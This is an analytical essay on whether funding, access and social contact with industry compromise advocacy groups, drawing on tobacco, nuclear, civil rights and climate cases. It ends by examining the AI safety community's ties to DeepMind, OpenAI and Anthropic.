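Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. Charities may be changing what they write in exchange for money, or companies may be giving money to charities that already agree with them on an upcoming rule. They think the second would require improbably precise targeting, but they cannot rule it out. Selective giving of this kind would still mislead a regulator who did not know about the grant, because the company would be choosing which independent voices got heard.

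Individual cases also suggest that money influences the groups that accept it. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, supposedly without conditions, to an association of children's dentists. Around that time the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence unclear. According to ProMarket, Save the Children dropped its campaign for a soda tax at about the time it received $5 million from PepsiCo in 2009. Either group might have had other reasons for the change, so these cases aren't conclusive.

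The size and terms of a grant probably matter a lot. At *Think Tank Funding in America*, a 2025 Quincy Institute panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez presented a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries. A fifth relied on one donor for at least 80% of their money. She argued that the structure of funding affects independence more than its source does, because long-term general funding lets a group set its own agenda, which groups dependent on short-term projects often can't do. That is plausible, but a survey of think tanks' own opinions doesn't test it.

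### Self-censorship in nuclear policy

Most of these studies compare what people published, so they would miss reports that people were afraid to write. Researchers have to ask people about those. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, by Egeland and Pelopidas, summarises their 2022 study of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks, *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* All 45 acknowledged funding from companies that help make nuclear weapons, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Funders who wanted to abolish the weapons gave very little by comparison.

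Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed think tank analysts and the funders' grant managers, and concluded that money influenced the work in three ways.

Censorship was rare. One analyst said a major funder's intervention ended an entire project. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) gives more examples from the study. Staff at one institute were told to write about terrorists instead of "government militarism". A former employee of another institute said it went bankrupt after a government under American nuclear protection withdrew funding because of the institute's critical work.

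Most of the analysts interviewed admitted that they had censored themselves, softening arguments or avoiding topics so as not to offend current or possible funders, and all of them thought this was a serious problem in the field. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare funders away. A grant manager confirmed that the fear was realistic, saying recipients knew they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal".

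Egeland and Pelopidas thought **perspective filtering** mattered most. Funders choose which institutes and questions to support, and institutes hire people whose views fit. The field as a whole can then lean towards what its funders want, even when individual analysts are sincere and never feel any pressure.

Funders had motives besides research. A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapons said it gave money partly to improve its brand and to make recipients think twice before harming its interests. The manager added, "If I wanted substantial, solid analysis, I would go elsewhere."

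The study's figure of 45 out of 45 calls for caution because it counts money from many governments as well as arms makers, and some of the think tanks got only a small part of their budget from these sources. It also leaves no comparison group. If every think tank takes the money, researchers cannot use it to explain why some are more critical than others unless they know how much each one gets, and most of the think tanks do not disclose that.

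Analysts with a grievance may be more willing to be interviewed, and no one can check the analysts' stories because the interviews were anonymous, which was necessary to get honest answers. The grant managers' admissions are more convincing because the managers had little to gain by making them.

Causes other than funding could explain why nuclear policy experts rarely propose drastic change. Analysts who want officials to read their work may propose only small adjustments, whoever funds them, because governments are not considering large ones. Pelopidas told the Quincy panel that the data came from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a think tank changed after it accepted a grant. An earlier analysis of nuclear industry money, published by Responsible Statecraft (2021), conceded that its researchers did not know how the money had influenced think tanks' work.

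Egeland and Pelopidas do not claim that everyone with such funding does poor or biased work. They have fairly strong evidence that analysts censor themselves, since so many admitted it, but much weaker evidence on how much this changed the policy debate.

Almost all of these accounts concern money. It is less clear how much people censor themselves just to keep access. BlackRock was reluctant to back climate proposals at companies it was talking to, and some people in AI safety reportedly fear criticising the labs. A desire to keep access could explain both, but it is hard to separate from other motives.

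### Agreeing with the room

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiments on conformity, reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), 123 college students each joined a group that was supposedly judging the length of lines. All the other members were working for the experimenter. In 12 of 18 rounds, they unanimously gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn came. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the students gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never went along with the group's wrong answers.

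Asch then changed who else was in the room:

| Change to the group | Effect on the student's errors |
|---|---|
| One opponent instead of many | Almost none: 3.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8%, with little further rise for larger groups |
| One ally who answers correctly | Errors fall to about a quarter of the usual level |
| A dissenter who is wrong, but less so than the majority | Errors fall by about a third |
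| A dissenter who is even more wrong than the majority | Errors fall to 9% |
| An ally who switches to the majority halfway through | Errors return to about the usual level |
| An ally who leaves halfway through | Errors rise, but less than after a switch |

So a single open dissenter, even a mistaken one, makes it much easier for others to resist the majority. A movement should therefore worry less about one member who meets executives than about several who all come back agreeing. Asch also found that everyone who had yielded underestimated how often they had done so, so there is reason to doubt people who are sure that contact has not affected them.

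Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect, though its size varies. Bond and Smith, in *Culture and conformity* (1996), reviewed 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. A British replication in 1980 found almost no conformity, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. But Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found an error rate of 33% among students in Bern, close to Asch's original. The rate was 25% among other students, randomly chosen to earn a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

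Franzen and Mader also asked students about politics. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of students agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over five questions. Because it compares students under opposite pressures, and nobody answered these questions alone, the shift from a student's private opinion may have been only about half as large.

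The experimenters controlled what the group said, so these studies can show that the group's statements caused the answers. But they measured what people said aloud to strangers, on moderate questions that many had perhaps never thought about. A campaigner who has spent years working for a cause would probably be harder to persuade. On the other hand, a campaigner who takes a job at a company will spend years with its staff and may want their friendship, and no experiment has lasted that long.

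*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports a smaller experiment in which people discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards, 38% of them changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. These figures are rough because the experiment had only 58 participants. Some people may also have changed their minds because they heard a good argument rather than because they felt pressure to conform.

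### When contact corrects a mistake

Campaigners can be wrong about the people they oppose, and meeting them may be the easiest way to find out. Psychologists have studied a related idea for decades, that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact were generally less prejudiced. This could be partly because tolerant people seek out more contact. In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Paluck, Green and Green found only 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. In these trials, contact still reduced prejudice on average, though it reduced racial and ethnic prejudice less.

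These studies usually treat warmer feelings towards the other group as a success, while critics of industry contact would see them as a warning sign. Both can be right, because a campaigner who starts to like a tobacco executive may have dropped an unfair stereotype, or may have become reluctant to criticise someone pleasant whose products are as harmful as before.

Researchers could test this better by asking campaigners to predict how a company's managers would answer a set of questions, then comparing the accuracy of campaigners who had met the managers with that of campaigners who had not. If contact made the predictions more accurate and left demands unchanged, the campaigners would have learned something from it without being co-opted.

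Contact can also change the other side, as the Pugwash talks on missile defence did. Asch's results suggest that an executive who comes alone to a movement's event, facing a united majority, may concede more there than at their own company. But the executive then returns to colleagues who disagree, so the concession may not last.

### Does disclosure protect against bias?

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but it is still far from universal. Three-quarters of the passive smoking reviews did not name their funding source, according to the BMJ. More than a third of the major American foreign policy think tanks in the Quincy Institute's database disclose nothing about their donors.

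Companies sometimes act as if disclosure would hurt them. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who planned to fund outside advocates for a pesticide and stressed "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the advocates' credibility. Disclosure also makes research possible. DeJong and colleagues could study the meals drug companies bought for doctors only because the companies' payments had become public.

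It is much less certain that people who know about a conflict of interest can correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. This was a laboratory game with small stakes, but it provides causal evidence, which most arguments about transparency lack.

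Readers who know who funded a study still can't tell how much to discount its findings. Company-sponsored drug trials do as well as others on the standard checks of study quality, so a careful reader who sees the company's name and looks for a flaw may find none. This is one argument for journals' bans on tobacco-funded research.

A donor's name can reassure people about the recipient. Michael Hartmann, who spent nearly 20 years on the staff of an American foundation, told the Quincy panel that the foundation asked applicants for their other sources of support. The staff used the answers partly for reassurance, because money from another foundation suggested that an applicant was safe to fund. A company's name might sometimes work the same way, in which case disclosing its support would lend the recipient legitimacy.

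Disclosure helps least with perspective filtering, because a list of donors cannot show which analysts an institute never hired or which questions it never asked. Egeland and Pelopidas call transparency only a first step. Pelopidas's research programme goes further by refusing money from both the nuclear weapons industry and disarmament campaigners.

### Which forms of contact carry the most risk?

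The table ranks forms of contact by the strength of the evidence linking them to changed judgement. Reasonable people could reverse the order of the second and third.

| Form of contact | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Charities' comments move towards a donor's in the year after a grant | Donors may time grants to suit views that charities already hold |
| Working among people who agree with each other | Conformity experiments, some of them randomised | Strangers, short sessions and answers given aloud |
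| Small gifts and meals | Doctors who accept a meal prescribe the promoted drug more | Some may have preferred the drug already |
| Private access without money | Interviews, and BlackRock's votes | Hard to separate from money and from shared views |
| Hosting an executive's talk | None | Nobody seems to have studied it |

Hosting comes last only because there is no evidence on whether it is safe. Audience members who listen to an executive for an hour take no money and are surrounded by fellow critics, so the results on funding probably overstate the risk to them. The organisers are at greater risk because they may have dinner with the speaker, hope for a return visit, or have a donor who wants the event to go well.

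Organisers could test the effect on audiences quite cheaply when more people want to attend a talk than the room can hold. They could assign places by lottery and survey all the applicants a few months later. The survey would need to ask what people thought of the company's conduct as well as how much they liked the speaker, and whether they had publicly criticised the company since the talk.

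## Does it help when some groups negotiate and others refuse?

Groups within a movement can decide separately whether contact with executives is worth the risk, so one can meet them while another pickets the building. Many activists think this works better than either approach alone, because a company may deal with the group it finds more reasonable to escape the other.

The Rainforest Action Network threatened Staples, the American office supplies chain, with protests to make it sell more recycled paper. Staples then asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help. But radicals can also discredit everyone who shares their cause, and companies have tried to exploit differences between groups to weaken the whole movement.

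### Who paid for the civil rights movement?

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect". The effect is positive when moderates gain support, money or concessions because radicals exist, and negative when moderates lose these because outsiders blame them for what the radicals do.

In a 1984 article and a later book, Haines studied the money that American civil rights organisations received from outside donors, including foundations, churches, companies and the government. The book ranks seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). According to Morgan's (1990) review, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while outside income at the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, fell after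 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven white donors towards the moderates, not away from the cause.

The Ford Foundation's grants fit this pattern. Its largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to two moderate groups, the Urban League and the NAACP, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

But 46% of Haines's income figures are estimates or missing. The records are better for the moderate groups, so their gains are more certain than the radicals' losses. The moderates' income also began to rise three years before students founded SNCC, so something else must have started the increase, even if fear of the radicals later added to it.

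Haines also argued that radicals helped pass the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, which met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. Morgan names the Black Panthers among these radicals, but they formed in 1966, after both laws had passed. Earlier unrest may well have frightened Congress into acting.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

Radicals usually differ from moderates in both their aims and their tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments designed to separate the effects of these differences.

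In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on factory farms, others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. The descriptions also differed in tactics. In some, members held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while in others they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment did the same with 1,656 people and two climate groups. In the radical version, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

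| Attitude to the moderate group | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification, climate (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Both gains in support are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. They came from the first group's tactics; its aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. The moderates probably just looked less extreme next to people throwing stones.

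In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by nearly a full point, about four times what the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design also favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other. In addition, no opponent tried to convince them that the groups were the same.

Refusing to meet executives is a much milder tactic than throwing stones at their employees. A group that turns down invitations and wants an industry shut down, or AI development paused, may have radical aims but ordinary tactics. These experiments give little reason to expect that such a group will make the negotiators more popular. Executives might react differently from the public, since they know what each group's demands would cost them, but the experiments didn't test that.

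### A week on the motorway

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Over about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and identified with it more.

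The researchers surveyed the same people twice, so the results can't be explained by the second survey reaching people who already cared more about the environment. But people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protests. The UN climate talks in Egypt opened at about the same time, and starting to follow climate news that week might have made people both more aware of Just Stop Oil and more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The researchers also saw some signs of polarisation.

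According to Waging Nonviolence (2023), Just Stop Oil had engaged with writing on radical flanks, including Andreas Malm's book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*. The group ended its campaign in March 2025, saying it had won its original demand the year before. Courts jailed four of its supporters for up to 30 months over a protest on the M25, according to Just Stop Oil (2025). The surveys cannot show whether the protests helped to change government policy, which would be a much larger benefit to weigh against those prison sentences than a little more support for another organisation.

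Feinberg, Willer and their colleague Chloe Kovacheff ran six other experiments, on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, and found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Two of these researchers also ran the experiments that found a benefit for moderates. The two sets of results are compatible if people need to know about a moderate group before they can prefer it. When the radicals are the only activists in the news, people may judge the cause by the radicals' behaviour.

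Chenoweth and Schock (2017) compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns for major political change and found that having an armed group alongside made no consistent difference to whether the campaigns succeeded.

### What divestment did to the climate debate

Radical aims may affect what people discuss more than which group they like. The writer Bill McKibben and his organisation, 350.org, campaigned for institutions to sell their fossil fuel shares. Selling shares is a moderate tactic, but McKibben portrayed the whole industry as a public enemy. Most climate advocates wanted controls on carbon without demonising any one industry.

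Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, then both at the University of Michigan, used software to analyze 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. According to The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, divestment spread rapidly as a topic, and the campaign affected the terms of the debate more than companies' finances. Journalists also began to write more about previously marginal ideas such as stranded assets, which are oil and coal reserves that could lose their value if governments restricted emissions. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman credits divestment with making these ideas mainstream.

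This is some of the evidence that the argument for divestment as stigma had been missing, but more news coverage is still far from a law. Financial journalists also had other reasons to take up the subject, since oil prices collapsed in 2014 and governments were preparing for the Paris climate talks. More coverage of stranded assets helps moderates only if they can use it to win concessions. Vox (2017) defines a positive flank effect as a stronger bargaining position for a coalition's core members, which a count of news articles can't measure.

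### Duchin's four kinds of activist

Companies have known for decades that some activists negotiate and others refuse. In 1991 Ronald Duchin, of the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, told the US National Cattlemen's Association how to defeat activists by treating each type differently. Carter describes the scheme in *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin*.

| Type | What they are like | What the company should do |
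|---|---|---|
| Radicals | Want to change the system | Isolate them |
| Idealists | Altruistic, with nothing to gain | Persuade them that their campaign hurts someone, so that they become realists |
| Realists | Accept gradual change within the system | Draw them into a compromise |
| Opportunists | Want power, success or fame | Let them share in a partial victory |

Duchin said the realists "should always receive the highest priority" and that the radicals would lose their credibility once the realists had made a deal. This turns the positive flank effect to the company's advantage, because the company rewards the moderates but weakens the radicals by doing so.

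The firm worked for cigarette companies. R.J. Reynolds was paying it $14,000 a month in late 1994, and Philip Morris asked it in 1992 for information on three tobacco control advocates. It also recruited veterans' organisations to oppose indoor air rules. Carter does not show that anyone applied the four-part scheme to tobacco control step by step. The closest precedent is the earlier boycott of Nestlé over infant formula, where Duchin's future partner Jack Mongoven helped win organisations over to the company's side and set up a monitoring commission that included former boycotters. This account of the boycott relies largely on two books by critics of the public relations industry. Duchin called Carter's article "almost totally untrue", which is hard to believe given how many company documents it quotes.

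### Project Sunrise

Philip Morris made a similar plan, Project Sunrise, which began in 1995 and was due to run until 2006. It aimed to keep smoking and the company socially acceptable. In a 1996 document quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise*, the company said that tobacco control drew its strength from its funding, credibility and unity, and proposed to attack all three, including by driving "a wedge between various anti groups".

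Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues for Philip Morris, recommended offering to work with moderate groups on laws to stop shops selling cigarettes to children. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the cooperation. If a group refused, the company could question whether it really cared about children, so refusing did not fully protect it.

| Aim | What Philip Morris did | What it only planned or failed to do |
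|---|---|---|
| Study its opponents | Consultants researched their leaders, money and priorities, and the company built a database | |
| Win over moderates | It approached health charities and funded youth organisations | A major funder of tobacco control refused to meet it |
| Reduce opponents' funding | It received copies of a congressman's letters urging tax investigations of two health charities | Its consultants doubted that Congress would cut anti-smoking programmes |
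| Discredit "extremists" | It set up a communications team and apparently drafted articles | Newspapers do not seem to have published the drafts |

Philip Morris's best-documented success in this period is ambiguous. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a large youth organisation, accepted the company's money for an anti-smoking programme, but tobacco control groups objected and many state and local clubs turned the programme down. Philip Morris concluded that it should approach local groups first, because its critics would find that harder to detect.

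In 2003 Philip Morris reportedly agreed terms for a tobacco regulation bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which it had earlier tried to get investigated. The bill failed, but the company publicly called the arrangement a "partnership", to the campaign's dismay.

The share of Americans with a favourable view of Philip Morris rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% a year later. It is unclear how much of that rise came from Project Sunrise, or when the project stopped. The documents that mention it end in 2000, but by then executives knew outsiders might read their files, so they may have continued the project and written less down.

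Philip Morris did not have to invent the disagreements it hoped to exploit, as the split over the 1997 settlement talks shows.

### Can a movement divide the labour on purpose?

Supporters of a division of labour often assume it arises naturally when a movement has many kinds of groups. Olzak and Ryo point out in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* that sociologists often assert that this diversity helps but rarely test the claim. Whether it helps probably depends on how the groups treat each other and what they ask for.

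Negotiators first have to decide how far to distance themselves from the refusers. The political scientist Devashree Gupta modelled this choice in 2002. Applied to a company, her model gives these outcomes:

| | Company concedes | Company refuses and is strong | Company refuses and is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderates stand apart** | Only the moderates gain | The whole movement loses | The movement becomes more radical |
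| **Moderates do not stand apart** | The whole movement gains | The whole movement loses | The whole movement wins |

Moderates can make a concession more likely by standing apart from radicals. According to Rooney's *Harmony in Discord* (2024), Gupta expects a government or company to reward moderates only if it can tell them from the radicals, feels vulnerable, and can make the concession without giving up too much. Chenoweth and Schock cite research finding that moderates in the Texas women's movement publicly distanced themselves from radicals and gained better access to politicians.

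Disowning refusers can help negotiators, so the common advice never to do it is too simple. But it can also give the company what Duchin wanted, a deal with the realists that leaves the radicals isolated. A safer course may be for negotiators to say that they use different methods but not call anyone an extremist, since the moderate groups in the experiments gained support without criticising the radicals. Negotiators would have good reason to go further if the radicals were violent.

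**Groups that refuse to negotiate can do as much damage if they punish those who do.** The "wanted" posters outside Matthew Myers's office in the 1990s made it harder for advocates to discuss the terms of the settlement. A later dispute was over the foundation that Philip Morris International had funded. Its new head, Cliff Douglas, who was one of the three advocates Philip Morris had asked Duchin's firm about in 1992, took the job only after the board agreed to break with the company. Newsday nevertheless still describes anti-smoking groups as fighting each other, "sometimes bitterly".

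Some pressure on negotiators is useful. Without the objections to 4-H's deal with Philip Morris, the company could have advertised many more local partners. Refusers can reasonably attack a deal's terms or ask who is paying for it. But treating anyone who attends a meeting as a traitor makes negotiators less likely to tell the rest of the movement what they are discussing.

The hardest condition to meet is that the groups that negotiate and the groups that refuse must want the company to change in the same direction. A company concedes partly to get rid of a problem. Suppose protests cost it $10 million a year and the change that negotiators want would cost $6 million. If the change would cut the damage from protests to $3 million, the company would avoid $7 million in losses and should agree. If the refusers would carry on almost as before, leaving $8 million of damage, it would avoid only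 $2 million and have no financial reason to make the change.

The civil rights laws came close to meeting this condition, because they gave moderates things that many radicals also wanted. The 1997 tobacco settlement did not meet it, because the negotiators offered the companies protection from the lawsuits that other advocates considered their best weapon. Nuclear disarmament had a milder version of the problem, since the scientists who negotiated limits on missile defence relied on a theory of deterrence that abolitionists rejected.

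Uniting both kinds of group in one organization is difficult. In June 1963, American civil rights leaders and white donors formed a council that included both SNCC and the NAACP. The council helped arrange the March on Washington that August, but it also used its control over donations to discourage civil disobedience and boycotts. The groups soon clashed again. Negotiators and refusers may do better to keep separate budgets and tell each other beforehand which concessions they would oppose.

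## What has closeness to lab leaders brought the AI safety community?

In AI safety, negotiators and refusers are hard to tell apart, because many of the people who worry most about advanced AI also build it. Some founded the leading companies, many more work at them, and their friends and former colleagues run organisations that test the companies' models. Tobacco and climate campaigners never had this much contact with the industries they opposed.

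Closeness to lab leaders has given the AI safety community information and a chance to be heard. But it also helped create the companies the community now fears, and safety-minded employees have had little visible success in stopping a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

### How the ties began

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg needed money for DeepMind, a company they were starting to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. They met the investor Peter Thiel through that year's Singularity Summit, a conference with close links to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that AGI could escape human control. Thiel became an early backer. Legg had also given talks about the dangers, so people who shared his worries could hope that a careful team would build AGI first. But DeepMind soon needed far more money, and Google bought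 it in 2014. DeepMind later spent years seeking more independence from Google but failed to get it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, brought AI researchers, company leaders and critics together in Puerto Rico. The organisers wanted mainstream researchers to take safety seriously, and they made progress. Participants signed an open letter on research priorities, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research. By the end of the year Musk and Sam Altman had also helped found another competitor, OpenAI, partly out of the same worry that had led Musk to fund the research, as they did not trust Google to control AGI.

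Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, mainly to gain a say in how it handled safety. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were already advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, but the board still had safety-minded members when it fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to quit. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out against the wishes of staff and investors.

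The Amodeis and several colleagues had left OpenAI by then, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic with early money from investors who shared their fears. They wanted to study safety on models close to the most advanced without racing to build bigger ones, but Anthropic is now one of the leaders of that race.

The community's early influence over AI companies did not last once the companies needed billions of dollars from someone else. Whether the community created the AI industry is less clear, because DeepMind might have found another investor, and Musk and Altman could have started OpenAI without a trip to Puerto Rico.

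### Did safety researchers help build the products they feared?

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that closeness to AI companies corrupted AI safety research. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so parts of the account are first-hand. Ngo says that people who joined the companies to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) ended up making the systems more capable, and that hardly anyone in the community objected in public.

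Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Christiano and others justified this work as a first step towards supervising AI smarter than its supervisors. Ngo thinks the next step never really came. Meanwhile, RLHF helped turn raw language models into products. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. ChatGPT grew out of this work and an earlier project, WebGPT. One alignment researcher who had joined WebGPT described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". He or she was among several who had joined because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest.

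Ngo tells similar stories about other companies. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to build larger models partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety there, moved to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model in 2020. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

Some of this is disputed. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good conversations. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that the comparison with the larger model probably makes RLHF look more effective than it is, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters. RLHF is also more defensible than the low-tar cigarette, because it seems to have made models better behaved. Ngo himself mentions an early Bing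 chatbot that was trained without RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs".

Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His complaint is that people did the opposite of what they said they were doing and that nobody held them to account. He blames "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a habit of assuming good faith.

Altman used to argue that rapid progress was safer, because if AI developers fell behind what the available chips could do, someone might later catch up in one sudden and dangerous jump. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make such a jump more likely. He concluded that Altman had not been honest about his motives. Altman could also have changed his mind, but few people in the community were asking him to explain.

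The most persuasive evidence is what Ngo writes about himself. While working on the essay, he found he had once downvoted a post that challenged the community's deference to AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and calls his past self "sycophantic". He also says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company.

Parts of this testimony deserve more weight than others. Ngo had little to gain by confessing, and the vote was recorded at the time. But he can only infer what other people were thinking, and he withdrew one accusation against Amodei after readers sent him new evidence. Selection could also explain much of the pattern. Someone who always wanted to build powerful AI could have called it alignment research from the start, without being changed by working at a company. Still, Ngo feared offending OpenAI enough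 to act on that fear, and laboratory experiments have found the same kind of conformity pressure in much weaker forms.

### How much of the field works at Anthropic?

By the spring of 2026, some people in the community argued that Anthropic employed more than half of all AI safety talent, weighted by skill, and that the field barely existed outside the company. Others called this an exaggeration. Many safety organisations have no connection to Anthropic, especially in policy, forecasting and public education. The claim is more plausible for technical research.

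Whether Anthropic employs a majority of safety researchers depends heavily on how much weight each researcher gets. If Anthropic had 100 safety researchers and everyone else had 150, Anthropic would employ 40% of them. If each of its researchers counted double for being more skilled, its share would rise to 57%. Nobody has an agreed way to measure skill, so calling Anthropic's share a "majority" means little.

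Technical researchers also have good reasons to gather at such companies. Some of the most worrying behaviour appears only in the largest models, and the companies do not publish everything they find. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. However, some company employees report having little more access than academics do, according to the same article.

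Even if they all joined for good reasons, the concentration makes the field more dependent on one company's judgement. If Anthropic is wrong about how hard alignment is, a large proportion of the people best able to notice will have colleagues, shares and careers that give them reasons not to. Some will notice anyway, but Ngo says no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over its decision to start pushing the frontier of AI capabilities.

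### Funders and self-censorship

Funding for the rest of the field is also concentrated. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI over roughly two years from January 2024, according to Transformer. Researchers, funders and company staff also share offices, friends and sometimes homes. The people Transformer interviewed thought everyone mostly handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

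Some people in the field say that funders discouraged them from criticising AI companies. These are individual accounts, and nobody seems to have tested them by interviewing grantees and grant managers, as Egeland and Pelopidas did in nuclear policy. Transformer published a long article about the problem even though Coefficient is its main funder, which is some evidence against a general ban on criticism.

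A funder can also shape research without silencing anyone. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the boom in mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, this is what Egeland and Pelopidas called perspective filtering, though the boom might also have happened because young researchers found the work interesting.

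Such influence could grow quickly. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees also plan to donate. One critic has proposed checking, over the next five years, whether organisations that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field.

The evidence of self-censorship is more direct inside the companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. The former employee also said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on publishing research into AGI's dangers. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

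Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well protected from commercial pressure, but doubts that researchers could avoid it as easily now. These accounts are compatible if the pressure grew as the company began to sell its models. They all come from people who left, so they may overstate how unhappy the remaining staff are.

### Have the companies' promises held?

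Safety frameworks are the community's best claim to have changed company policy. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, based on ideas it had developed with METR. Under it, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities and would not go on to more powerful ones until it had protections to match. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted their own policies.

Contact probably explains the content of these policies, since the idea came from people who knew the companies well and had friends there. Outside pressure helps explain their timing. The British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. The companies also had a commercial reason, because a voluntary policy can make a law look less necessary. British cigarette makers valued their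 voluntary agreements for the same reason.

OpenAI's and DeepMind's policies were looser than Anthropic's from the start. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its own, dropping what many readers had taken as a promise to pause if its models became too dangerous. It argued that a company that held back alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023. **A promise that a company will keep only if its competitors do the same is a request for regulation, and the community should have treated it as one.**

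Critics of Anthropic make a similar complaint about its release of frontier models. Several people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, reportedly came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors'. In 2024 it released a model that it described as the most capable available. Some employees have said that the company never explicitly committed to holding back. The conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check who is right, and the investors had nothing in writing to hold the company to.

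Anthropic did show some restraint, and Ngo gives it credit for that. It had trained an early version of its Claude model by the spring of 2022 but held off releasing it until after a competitor released ChatGPT.

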